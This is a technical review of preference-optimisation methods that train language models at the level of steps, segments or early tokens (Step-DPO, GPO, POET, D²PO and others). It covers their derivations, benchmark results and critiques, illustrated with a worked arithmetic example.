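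$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,c^w_k S^w_k-\beta\,c^l_k S^l_k\big)\right]$$

Here $c_k$ is a weight based on the sentence's score, and $N$ is the number of sentences in the response with fewer sentences. The published code also sums one log-sigmoid per pair of sentences. This form of loss therefore predates Autoregressive DPO, which contributes the derivation from prefix rewards and a version that needs only the original verdict.

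2D-DPO pairs the best sentence of the chosen response with the worst sentence of the rejected one, then the second best with the second worst, and drops any sentences left over. This avoids padding and accidental shifts in position, but the paired sentences may be unrelated.

Li and colleagues write that the scores also weaken the updates to better parts of a rejected response, but their printed code appears to do the opposite. Suppose a rejected response has two selected sentences, with scores of 1 and 3. The code converts these to 1.25 and 1.75 and divides both by their average. If the margins are equal, the update that makes the better sentence less likely is then 1.4 times as strong as the one for the worse sentence. This contradicts the stated aim unless another part of the program reverses the scores beforehand.

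The labels seem fairly good. Five people checked GPT-4's ratings on 500 examples, and their majority vote accepted between 84.7% (for completeness) and 99.4% (for safety) of the ratings.

The gains over DPO were small. Qwen2-7B-Instruct won 30.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 29.4% with DPO, and each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 31.5%, against 29.1% with DPO and 30.7% before training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gains over DPO on the same two benchmarks were 1.1 and 0.4 points. All methods used a $\beta$ of 0.2, which was the best of five values Li and colleagues tried for 2D-DPO. They report no such search for DPO. They also didn't compare their two losses using the same scores, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of moving the sum.

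2D-DPO consistently diverged less from the reference model than DPO did, on both chosen and rejected responses, so making several comparisons per pair doesn't always cause more drift. But the units were whole sentences, the runs lasted only 700 steps, and all methods included a small imitation loss, so the result may not carry over to hundreds of units per pair.

### Boundaries that follow the meaning

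Equal-sized cuts don't depend on what the text means. *HiPO* (2026) divides a response by function into three parts: a refined version of the question, the thinking about how to approach it, and the final answer. Each part has its own preference loss, and training minimises their weighted sum. A refined question is always compared with another refined question, even if one is twice as long. The method only works when every response follows the same template.

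*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that carry out long tasks, where the smallest unit is an action. Fetching an apple from a fridge takes several actions, such as walking there, opening the door and taking the apple, and none is much use alone. The paper's method, HPL, therefore compares groups of actions as well as single steps and complete runs.

They cut expert runs into groups in four ways:

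- a fixed number of groups
- a fixed number of actions per group
- a new group wherever the reference model is very uncertain about the next action
- groups that a language model such as GPT-4o identifies as subtasks

Gao and colleagues expected the last method to give the best groups. For each expert group, the reference model generates an alternative that starts from the same point and has the same number of actions.

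HPL argues for medium-sized units, or groups of actions, because they reduce noise in the labels. It estimates a group's reward by sampling continuations from the end of the group. When the total number of samples is limited, estimating the reward after every action leaves only a few samples for each estimate, which makes the labels noisy. Groups require fewer estimates, so each can use more samples. Autoregressive DPO avoids this trade-off only by reusing one preference judgment for all its comparisons.

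HPL did better than earlier methods on three agent benchmarks. But it trains at all three levels and moves from easy groups to harder ones, so the overall result doesn't show how much the choice of unit contributed.

Boundaries can also come from the language model's uncertainty about the next token. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) start a new segment wherever the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a cut-off. They assume that the rest of a phrase is easier to predict than its first token. In the pens problem, the digit after "20 − 12 =" could start a segment, because the model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.6. The full stop after it would not start one, because its probability is 0.98.

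They then train a reward model that scores every segment, but they average those scores before making a single Bradley–Terry comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{T'_w}\sum_{i=1}^{T'_w}r^w_i-\frac{1}{T'_l}\sum_{i=1}^{T'_l}r^l_i\right)\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for segment $i$, and $T'_w$ and $T'_l$ are the numbers of segments in the two responses. Training compares the average rewards of the two responses, so they can have different numbers of segments, and no individual segment has to be preferred over another. Averaging also means that adding a mediocre sentence to a strong answer lowers its score. Yin and colleagues chose averaging after looking at their data, and note that other datasets may need a different rule.

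They used the segment rewards for reinforcement learning with PPO and reported competitive gains over whole-response and token-level rewards on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Some segments contained around twenty tokens, so they split each segment's reward evenly among its tokens to give PPO more frequent feedback. In this approach, changing the segment size changes where the rewards go but leaves one comparison per pair, whereas in Autoregressive DPO, changing the unit size also changes the number of comparisons.

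## Comparing two next steps after the same prefix

Autoregressive DPO and TBPO compare pieces of text that follow different prefixes, so the next-token normaliser causes a problem for them. Comparing two continuations of the same prefix avoids this problem but requires different data. Somebody has to find a good place to branch and obtain two continuations from it.

The best-known method of this kind is Step-DPO. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) point out that wrong solutions to mathematics problems usually start well and go wrong partway through. Step-DPO therefore rejects only the first wrong step, whereas DPO rejects the whole solution, including the good steps.

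### A normaliser that cancels

Write $s_{<k}$ for the correct steps before step $k$, $s^w$ for a correct next step and $s^l$ for an incorrect one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Step}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^w\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^w\mid x,s_{<k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^l\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^l\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)\right]$$

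This is the DPO loss with the earlier steps added to the prompt, and the same derivation applies. The reward of a next step is $\beta$ times its log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(x,s_{<k})$, where the normaliser $Z$ now sums over possible next steps. Both steps follow the same prompt and prefix, so the normaliser term cancels exactly when their rewards are subtracted and doesn't need to be estimated or set to one. The tokens inside the two steps have different prefixes once the steps diverge, but the loss sums the token log-ratios within each step and compares only the two totals.

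In the pens problem, the prefix is "The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars." and the compared steps are "20 − 12 = 8." and "20 − 12 = 6." Only the 8, the 6 and the full stops after them can change the margin. The pair doesn't contain the closing sentence, so Step-DPO, unlike DPO, can't lower its loss by changing the probability of the word "Mia". If the failed solution had opened with "Four pens at 3 dollars each cost 12 dollars.", Step-DPO would treat that correct opening as context rather than as part of the losing response.

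### Building the pairs

Lai and colleagues build their dataset in three stages, shown here on the pens problem:

1. The starting model solves problems with known answers, and a prompt makes it number its steps. A program keeps the solutions with wrong answers, such as the one that ends with 6 dollars.
2. A person or GPT-4 reads the steps in order and stops at the first error. Step 1 passes, and "20 − 12 = 6" becomes the rejected step.
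3. The starting model continues several times from the correct steps. The program keeps continuations that reach 8 dollars and takes the first step of one of them, "20 − 12 = 8", as the chosen step.

A right answer can follow a wrong step, so the chosen steps may need a second check. The checker only has to find errors, not write mathematics.

If the checker flags a step before the first real error, training lowers the probability of a correct step. If it flags a step too late, the shared prefix already contains an error, and the chosen step has to lead to the right answer despite it. Requiring the chosen continuation to end correctly gives some protection against choosing a bad step, but none against rejecting a correct one.

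Letting the starting model write the replacement seems to help. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored 54.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, before training, 55.1% after training with GPT-4's corrections of the wrong steps, and 55.8% after training with its own replacements. Lai and colleagues argue that GPT-4's wording is so unlikely under the reference model that its probability is hard to raise through training. With 5,000 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so this experiment alone is weak evidence.

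Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found something similar when they trained only on correct solutions. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions it had sampled itself worked as well as training it on about twice as much data from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even with one solution per problem, the model's own solutions led to accuracy more than a percentage point higher.

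### What Step-DPO achieved in 2024

Lai and colleagues trained on about 10,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after Step-DPO. The first four models had only supervised fine-tuning beforehand.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 → 55.8 | 88.2 → 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 54.9 → 56.9 | 90.0 → 90.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 56.9 → 59.5 | 92.2 → 93.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 → 64.7 | 92.9 → 93.9 |
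| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4 → 70.8 | 92.4 → 94.0 |

At the time, 70.8% on MATH was higher than the scores of Claude 3 Opus and an earlier version of GPT-4, though newer models have since scored far higher. Larger models gained more, and Lai and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning had left more of these models' ability unused. The last model in the table went from five correct answers to four on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition.

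In a direct comparison with 5,000 pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 62.5% and 64.1%. The larger model's gain amounts to 80 problems and is probably real, but Step-DPO also used a checker's labels showing where each solution failed, which DPO lacked. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the extra labels and the loss.

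Later gains were smaller. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trained seven models on the original 10,000 pairs, and accuracy rose by an average of 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. Newer models such as Qwen3-8B were trained on steps written by other models, which may explain part of the difference.

### Other ways to choose and weight steps

According to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Step-Controlled DPO specifies a reasoning step in advance and generates a synthetic failure there. For the pens problem, a developer could pick step 2 of the correct solution and generate a faulty version from that point, without having to search a failed solution for its first error. But the errors are partly artificial, and they help only if they resemble the ones the model makes by itself.

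Xu, Mao and colleagues object in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one and depends on people or GPT-4 to find it. They train a process reward model on the language model's own data and use its scores for every step in the chain. In the pens problem, scores would also go to the correct first step, which Step-DPO uses only as context, and to the consistent last sentence, which it drops.

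Scoring every step uses more of each solution but is less simple than comparing steps after a shared prefix. Once two solutions diverge, their later steps follow different text, so a loss that compared those steps one by one would again contain a normaliser that does not cancel.

*CPL* (2024) raises a different objection, that fixing first errors explores too few of the possible solutions. Its method, Step-APO, puts estimates of each step's advantage into the DPO loss, so a pair's effect can depend on how much its two steps differ in advantage. Liu and colleagues also describe MCTS-DPO, which, like rStar-Math, takes its pairs from a search tree.

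Developers can also replace the checker with sampling. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses Step-DPO as a baseline, labels each step with a process reward model instead of GPT-4. The model bases each label on at least eight completions sampled from that step onward.

### A good step for whom?

Step-DPO's checker judges whether a step is correct, while labels from sampling also depend on who writes the rest.

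Suppose two first steps for the pens problem are "The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars." and "Let c be the change, so 4 × 3 + c = 20." A model that is poor at algebra might reach the correct answer 80% of the time after the first step and only 50% of the time after the second. A stronger model might succeed 97% of the time after the first and 99% after the second, which would reverse the preference.

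Setlur and colleagues define the Q-value of a step as the chance of success when a chosen policy $\tilde\pi$ finishes the solution, and they treat the choice of $\tilde\pi$ as part of the method. This policy could be the fine-tuned model itself, but they mostly use a best-of-five policy, which samples five completions and succeeds if any is correct.

| Success rate with one completion | Success rate with the best of five |
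|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 80% | 99.97% |

When answers are either right or wrong, a best-of-five policy keeps the steps in the same order but changes the gaps between them. The difference between success rates of 50% and 80% almost vanishes, while the difference between 0% and 10% quadruples. The policy therefore singles out steps from which the model almost never recovers. It also makes most Q-values easier to estimate, because a success rate near 100% varies little from sample to sample. But the trained model may get only one attempt, and then the difference between 50% and 80% matters.

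### Preferences that follow the advantage

Here a step's advantage is how much it changes the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues prove that Step-DPO-style training on these advantages has the same solution as a weighted form of imitation. Theorem 5.3 in *GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a close variant, and its proof follows the same strategy.

The setting is as follows. The reference model writes a prefix and two possible next steps. A Bradley–Terry model with the advantages as scores then picks the winner, so $s^w$ beats $s^l$ with probability $\sigma\big(A(s_{<k},s^w)-A(s_{<k},s^l)\big)$. The model that minimises the DPO loss on these pairs also maximises

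$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\sum_{k}e^{A(s_{<k},s_k)/\beta}\,\log\pi(s_k\mid x,s_{<k})\right]$$

Researchers call this advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. The model learns to imitate the reference model's solutions, with more weight on steps that have a higher advantage.

The reason is short. At a given prefix, the DPO derivation with $A$ as the reward gives

$$\pi(s\mid x,s_{<k})\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x,s_{<k})\,e^{A(s_{<k},s)/\beta}$$

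In the imitation objective, the same prefix contributes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{A/\beta}\log\pi$, summed over possible steps. A weighted sum of log-probabilities is largest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights, which gives the same formula.

In the pens problem, suppose the reference model writes "20 − 12 = 8" with probability 0.6, that this step always leads to success, and that any other step always leads to failure. The chance of success before the step is 0.6, so the advantage is 0.4 for the correct step and −0.6 for any other. With a $\beta$ of 1, the imitation objective gives the correct step a weight of 1.49 and a wrong one a weight of 0.55. The optimal model then writes the correct step with probability 0.80.

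The theorem assumes exact advantages, comparisons that cover every relevant prefix and step, and a model flexible enough to fit them all. A real network can't fit every prefix exactly, so a better fit on some prefixes can mean a worse fit on others. The two objectives may make this tradeoff differently, even though their ideal solutions are the same.

It also needs noisy labels. Advantages based on success rates differ by at most 1, so a step that always succeeds should beat one that always fails only 73% of the time. In a dataset like Step-DPO's, the correct step always wins. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, so training can push the probability of "20 − 12 = 8" well past 0.80.

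### One round of improvement

As in TBPO's theorem, a fixed policy generates the rest of the solution, so the result is one round of improvement over the sampling model rather than the best model RLHF could reach.

In the earlier two-token example, $aa$ has a reward of 4, $ab$ has 0, and responses that begin with $b$ have 2. The first round leaves the chance that the first token is $a$ at 50%, although it is 79% under the RLHF optimum. But the same round raises the chance of a second $a$ after the first to 98%.

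If developers now sample new solutions from the improved model, those beginning with $a$ have an average reward of 3.93, compared with 2 for those beginning with $b$. The second round raises the chance of beginning with $a$ to 87%, above the RLHF optimum. Further rounds would push that chance towards 100% if developers measured drift only from the latest model each time, because there would be no penalty for drifting from the original model.

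With a best-of-five policy, some of this would happen in the first round. The policy's average reward after $a$ would be 3.88, which would raise that token's probability to 87%. Setlur and colleagues see this as the advantage of using such a policy, since the solution improves on a policy that is better than the sampling model.

### Cutting wrong solutions at the error

Setlur and colleagues used a simpler method in most of their experiments. For each problem, they sampled eight wrong solutions and estimated the Q-value of every step. They cut off each wrong solution after the first step with the lowest Q-value, which they call the first pit, and paired the remaining prefix with a complete correct solution.

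For the pens problem, the chosen text would be the full correct solution and the rejected text "The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. 20 − 12 = 6." The normaliser still cancels because the loss makes one comparison after the same prompt. But the two texts needn't share a prefix beyond the prompt. If the rejected text worded its correct steps differently from the chosen text, training would push down the probability of those steps, as in DPO. The experiments therefore test the benefit of cutting the text off after the error more directly than they test the theorem.

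With DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B, the method matched supervised fine-tuning that used about eight times as much synthetic data. However, extra data brought only small gains. According to the paper's fitted curves, eight times the data reduces the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

Standard DPO, which paired correct and incorrect solutions without regard to the error, did no better than the fine-tuned model. Setlur and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for DPO and still couldn't fully prevent it from making the model worse, so a badly chosen $\beta$ is a less likely explanation for DPO's poor result than in many comparisons of this kind.

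Finding the pits takes a lot of computation. A best-of-five estimate needs at least five completions per step, so eight wrong solutions with eight steps each require at least 320 extra generations for one problem.

### GPO: branching at the critical step

To choose where to branch, GPO (Guided Pivotal Optimization) samples a solution, estimates each step's advantage from four completions, and picks the step with the highest advantage, the one that most increased the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues' method instead cuts at the point where success has become least likely.

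In the DPO version, the model writes one successful and one unsuccessful continuation from the critical step, and training compares them. Yu, Wu and colleagues call the method in their theorem a conceptual variant because it compares single steps, whereas GPO as they ran it compares everything after the branch. The two continuations still share a prefix, whose tokens drop out of the DPO loss, but the final sentences can again contribute to the margin.

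The experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. MATH here means a 500-problem subset. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Test | Before training | DPO | GPO with DPO | PPO | GPO with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 59.97 | 63.20 | 64.25 | 61.82 | 63.48 |
| MATH | 71.60 | 82.40 | 86.80 | 79.60 | 87.80 |
| GSM8K | 86.50 | 86.05 | 88.48 | 86.96 | 87.44 |
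| MMLU | 54.09 | 57.08 | 58.93 | 56.66 | 59.39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.80 | 48.28 | 51.93 | 47.47 | 51.05 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.33 | 20.00 | 26.67 | 26.67 | 30.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.67 | 20.00 | 26.67 | 23.33 | 26.67 |

GPO improved on DPO in every test, by 1 to 7 points. The largest gains, on the two AIME tests, amount to two problems per test. The gains on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, are more reliable because those tests have thousands of questions.

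Another experiment supports branching at the critical step. With PPO, this gave 87.9% on MATH, while branching at a random step gave 79.9%, almost the same as ordinary PPO. So restarting partway through a solution helped little unless the new attempt began at the critical step.

Yu, Wu and colleagues also showed five solutions to 50 students and asked them to pick the most critical of four steps. Between 44% and 88% chose the step GPO had selected, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But the other three steps were chosen at random, which may have made the task easy.

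The sampling made offline data preparation take 1.8 times as long and PPO training 1.9 times as long. Results improved with more completions per step up to about twelve, so developers can limit the sampling without losing much.

### Where does a step end?

Numbered steps suit school mathematics, but much other text has no obvious steps. GPO instead starts a new step at every line break, merges steps of fewer than 30 words with the previous one, and allows at most 15 steps in offline training. With further grouping, GPO scored 36% on a set of hard problems that require long contexts, 7 points above DPO.

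A rough boundary does less harm here than in Autoregressive DPO, because the method doesn't have to match the steps of two different responses. The shared prefix can end at any point. A poorly placed boundary mainly makes the comparison less precise, for example by putting a correct calculation and a wrong one in the same rejected step.

In agent tasks, actions provide natural boundaries between steps. Liu and colleagues' method, CausalFlow, changes individual steps in a failed run to find which ones caused the failure, then pairs the wrong versions with the corrected ones. Open-ended writing is harder because it may lack both clear steps and a final answer that a program can check.

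### Refreshing the pairs

The prefixes in Step-DPO's dataset come from the model before training. As training changes how the model writes, the model will produce prefixes that the dataset doesn't contain, and the labels for old prefixes will apply to continuations it no longer writes. One remedy is to collect new pairs as training proceeds.

*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) does this with two policies. A planner writes a short description of the next step, such as "calculate the change", and an executor writes the step itself. The executor is the base model, and the planner is a small LoRA module added to it. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, divided the training solutions into steps, so the boundaries follow the meaning.

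Each round of training uses about 3,000 prompts. At four points in each solution, the current policies write two candidates, and eight continuations from each candidate estimate its chance of success, $g$. The candidates form a pair only if

$$\log g(s^w)-\log g(s^l)>0.4$$

In each pair, one candidate must be about one and a half times as likely to succeed as the other. Training alternates between pairs of plans and pairs of detailed steps, and the two options in each pair follow the same context. The current model then becomes the reference model for the next round.

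One round needs roughly 190,000 continuations, so Xiong and colleagues often use a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write them. The choice of model again matters, since a small model may fail after steps from which a larger one could succeed. They use weights to correct for the difference between the two models, and argue that training requires only the ranking of the two candidates. In their tests, the small model estimated success about as accurately as an 8-billion-parameter one. For the two hardest benchmarks, they used the base model instead.

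The threshold filters out less noise than it seems to. When the small model is close to the base model, the estimate is nearly a plain count of successes. If two candidates both have a true success rate of 20% and each gets eight continuations, their counts will differ enough to form a pair nearly three times in four. At a true rate of 80%, this happens about one time in seven. Hard problems will therefore produce many pairs whose labels are due to chance. These errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, but they waste training.

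Xiong and colleagues report that their system is more accurate on mathematics, science and logic tests than supervised distillation and strong preference-training and reinforcement-learning baselines, and that its performance declines more slowly on long chains of reasoning. But the system combines step comparisons with a planner, a summarising model and about 80,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, so it is hard to tell from its overall lead how much the comparisons contributed.

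### Starting from a wrong prefix

Even with fresh data, Step-DPO has another gap because its prefixes contain only correct steps, whereas a model in use sometimes has to continue after making a mistake.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* addresses this by following Step-DPO with a second training stage, called SFS-DPO. In this stage, the shared prefix ends with the wrong step. The chosen continuation points out the error and gives the correct step, while the rejected one continues without acknowledging the error.

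In the pens problem, the prefix would end with "20 − 12 = 6." The chosen text would be something like "That is wrong. 20 − 12 = 8.", and the rejected text would be "Mia has 6 dollars left." The rejected sentence follows correctly from the step before it, which made it a poor target for DPO, but it is a sensible target here because the chosen text corrects the mistake.

The second stage needs no new labels. It rearranges 8,416 of the original Step-DPO samples and adds fixed phrases that signal a correction. In a variant called SFS-DPO-R, GPT-4o also explains each error.

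The paper tests Step-DPO alone on the same seven models, which separates the first stage from the second.

| Average change in accuracy (points) | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO compared with the original model | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| SFS-DPO compared with Step-DPO | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| SFS-DPO-R compared with Step-DPO | +0.5 | +0.6 |

SFS-DPO beat Step-DPO in 11 of 14 comparisons, but the differences are small, and SFS-DPO also trained for four more epochs. The models that gained least tended to be newer, and the paper suggests that these models already corrected themselves more often.

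Results on two smaller tests from outside the training data varied widely. On Chinese university entrance problems, Step-DPO alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's score from 57.4% to 67.0% but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.2 points.

### Compared with reinforcement learning on checkable answers

When a program can check the final answer, developers can skip preference pairs and reward correct solutions directly, so the model learns from its own current attempts. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists the lack of such exploration among DPO's main limitations. Xiong and colleagues reply that the reward comes only once the whole solution is complete, after several thousand tokens, and gives little indication of which step went wrong.

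The GPO experiments offer the most direct comparison, because their PPO runs used rule-based rewards. GPO with DPO scored higher than ordinary PPO on six of the seven tests and tied on the other. But when PPO also branched at critical steps, each version scored higher on three tests and they tied on one. Where training branched therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it used preference pairs or reinforcement learning. All of these runs trained only small LoRA modules, so large-scale reinforcement learning might compare differently.

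The comparison by Xiong and colleagues is less even. One of their baselines, SimpleRL, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions that their own system learned from.

Step-DPO can also improve a model that has already been trained with reinforcement learning. When Lai and colleagues applied it to DeepSeekMath-RL, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 53.2% on MATH and from 88.2% to 88.7% on GSM8K.

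## Early tokens and the falling likelihood of preferred responses

Step-DPO puts the comparison at the point where a solution goes wrong. Ordinary chat data has no labels for such a point, so some methods concentrate training on the beginning of the response instead. Early tokens affect more of the response than late ones because they become context for everything after them. But DPO's margin is an unweighted sum over tokens, so a log-ratio of 0.3 counts the same on the first token as on the five-hundredth.

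Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, see this as a mismatch between training and generation. A model is least certain about its first tokens, and early mistakes tend to spread because the model generates later tokens from them. But DPO can reach a large total margin even when the openings of the two responses have almost the same reward.

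The theory of advantages weakens this argument. Under the optimal model, a token's log-ratio already reflects its effect on everything that follows, so an early token that determines the response needs no extra weight. DPO also doesn't neglect early tokens in practice. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three instruction-tuned models with their DPO versions and found that next-token probabilities had changed most at early positions. They take this as a reason to emphasise those positions further, but it could equally mean that DPO already emphasises them enough.

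A better argument is that, when data is limited, the small, irrelevant log-ratios of hundreds of late tokens add noise to the margin and can obscure the effect of the few tokens that mattered.

### POET: cutting both responses to the same length

Xiao and colleagues' method, POET, cuts both responses to the length of the shorter one. If the chosen response has 150 tokens and the rejected one has 400, training uses the whole chosen response and the first 150 tokens of the rejected one. POET then applies the usual DPO or SimPO loss, with one comparison per pair.

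They prove that this need not change the optimal model. Suppose a prefix of $k$ tokens is worth the reward collected so far plus the value $V^*$ of the state $s_{k+1}$ it leads to. The telescoping sum from *From r to Q* then gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}r(s_i,y_i)+V^*(s_{k+1})=V^*(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)}$$

Both responses share the prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels, and a Bradley–Terry comparison of their prefixes becomes the DPO formula applied to those prefixes.

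The proof assumes that verdicts follow the values of the prefixes, but POET reuses the verdict on the finished responses. To check whether that verdict still holds, Xiao and colleagues had a language model finish the shortened response again. They then used the reward model ArmoRM to compare the new version with the uncut response. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4%, 93.8% and 98.5% of pairs in three set-ups.

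These rates are much higher than the agreement that Xie and colleagues found for prefixes of 5 or 50 tokens. The difference makes sense because POET keeps one response whole and often removes little from the other. In the 98.5% set-up, ArmoRM had also chosen the original winners, which accounts for some of the agreement.

The next table shows scores before and after adding POET, in percent, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The first two models had only supervised fine-tuning beforehand.

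| Model and loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 12.9 → 24.7 | 10.6 → 17.7 | 11.2 → 14.6 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 20.0 → 24.2 | 18.0 → 23.7 | 16.0 → 17.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 16.9 → 28.4 | 14.4 → 21.4 | 18.6 → 25.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 28.0 → 33.8 | 25.3 → 32.3 | 13.5 → 14.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 65.9 → 70.4 | 63.3 → 58.2 | 36.3 → 29.1 |
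| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, DPO | 78.4 → 79.7 | 76.1 → 72.2 | 61.2 → 61.7 |

The gains are large for the first two models, but the results are mixed for the instruction-tuned ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7 points on Arena-Hard. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 became about a fifth shorter, which may explain why its plain win rate fell while its length-controlled win rate rose.

POET did especially well on safety. On 500 harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 45.2% with DPO to 82.1% with POET for Mistral-7B, and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama-3-8B. The first words of a response usually show whether it refuses or complies, so cutting the end removes little information about safety.

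Mathematics is a harder case because the token that makes an answer right or wrong may come last. Like TBPO, POET ignores everything past the length of the shorter response, so it can cut off the error in a longer rejected response and train the model against the correct text that remains. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not apply to such tasks.

### Equal lengths or early tokens?

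Cutting a pair this way removes late tokens and also gives both responses the same number of tokens. Two of the experiments by Xiao and colleagues help to separate the effects of these two changes.

One experiment kept the same percentage of each response, so the lengths stayed unequal. With DPO on Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate was 14.1% when only the first quarter was kept, 17.2% with the first half and 12.9% with full responses. Starting from equal lengths and then keeping only a quarter gave 23.5%, close to POET's 24.7%. Late tokens therefore added little, but dropping them without equalizing lengths produced less than half of POET's gain.

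The other experiment used SamPO, which equalises the number of tokens by picking them at random instead of from the beginning. It reached 22.4% with DPO, so most of POET's improvement over DPO may come from removing the difference in length. With SimPO, which already averages over tokens, SamPO scored 19.6%, slightly below SimPO alone, while POET reached 24.2%, so early tokens may matter more in that case.

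Xiao and colleagues suggest that POET works best when truncating the responses doesn't change which one is preferred. With SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, POET lowered the score by 2.8 points when 93.8% of rankings stayed the same after truncation, and raised it by 2.0 and 2.9 points when 98.5% and 98.9% did. However, Mistral-7B had the lowest share of unchanged rankings, 91.4%, and the largest gain.

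### Temporal decay

Shao and colleagues keep every token but reduce its weight with distance from the start. Their method, D²PO, uses the margin

$$m_\gamma=\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\gamma^t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_t\mid y^w_{<t},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_t\mid y^w_{<t},x)}-\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\gamma^t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_t\mid y^l_{<t},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_t\mid y^l_{<t},x)}$$

where counting starts at zero and $\gamma$ is slightly below one. A $\gamma$ of 1 gives DPO. The best setting in their tests, 0.98, produces these weights:

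| Tokens before this one | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 14 (the digits in the pens pair) | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.02 |

The weights in a response add up to at most 50, and the first 50 tokens account for 64% of that maximum. A 300-token response and a 1,000-token response have almost the same total weight, so decay also removes most of the effect of length. But it also means that an error after 200 tokens has almost no effect on training.

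To justify the decay, Shao and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much reward the trained policy loses compared with the optimal one. With $H$ for the maximum number of tokens, $S$ for the sum of the weights, $R$ for the largest possible token reward and $D$ for the average distance between the two policies' next-token probabilities, the limit is

$$2(H-S)R+2S^2DR$$

The first term falls as $\gamma$ rises and the second grows, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that the best $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $D$ is fixed, the limit is lowest at $S=1/(2D)$, so for responses of 500 tokens, plain DPO would be best if $D$ were below 0.001. The formula supports decay only when the trained policy is far enough from the optimal one.

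The experiments give better support. Each cell in the table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the Arena-Hard win rate, after training on responses that the starting model wrote.

| Model | DPO | SamPO | D²PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.6 / 42.4 | 47.2 / 35.8 | 53.5 / 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 53.4 / 56.7 | 55.2 / 55.2 | 59.7 / 66.4 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 53.3 / 59.0 | 53.0 / 58.3 | 62.1 / 62.3 |

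Using equal token counts helped little here, so equal length can't explain these gains. Four people who compared Gemma's answers also preferred D²PO to DPO. With ties counted as half a win, D²PO won 67% of 200 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 69% on Arena-Hard. With the original UltraFeedback responses, the length-controlled gains over DPO were smaller, at 2 to 5 points.

Decay may help partly for the same reason that smaller units do. In a 500-token response, the weights add up to 50 instead of 500, which slows the growth of the margin much as a smaller $\beta$ would. Shao and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for both methods. Xiao and colleagues tested decay on Mistral-7B, using a $\beta$ of 0.01 for DPO. Decay raised DPO's score only from 12.9% to 15.1% and lowered SimPO's from 20.0% to 12.5%.

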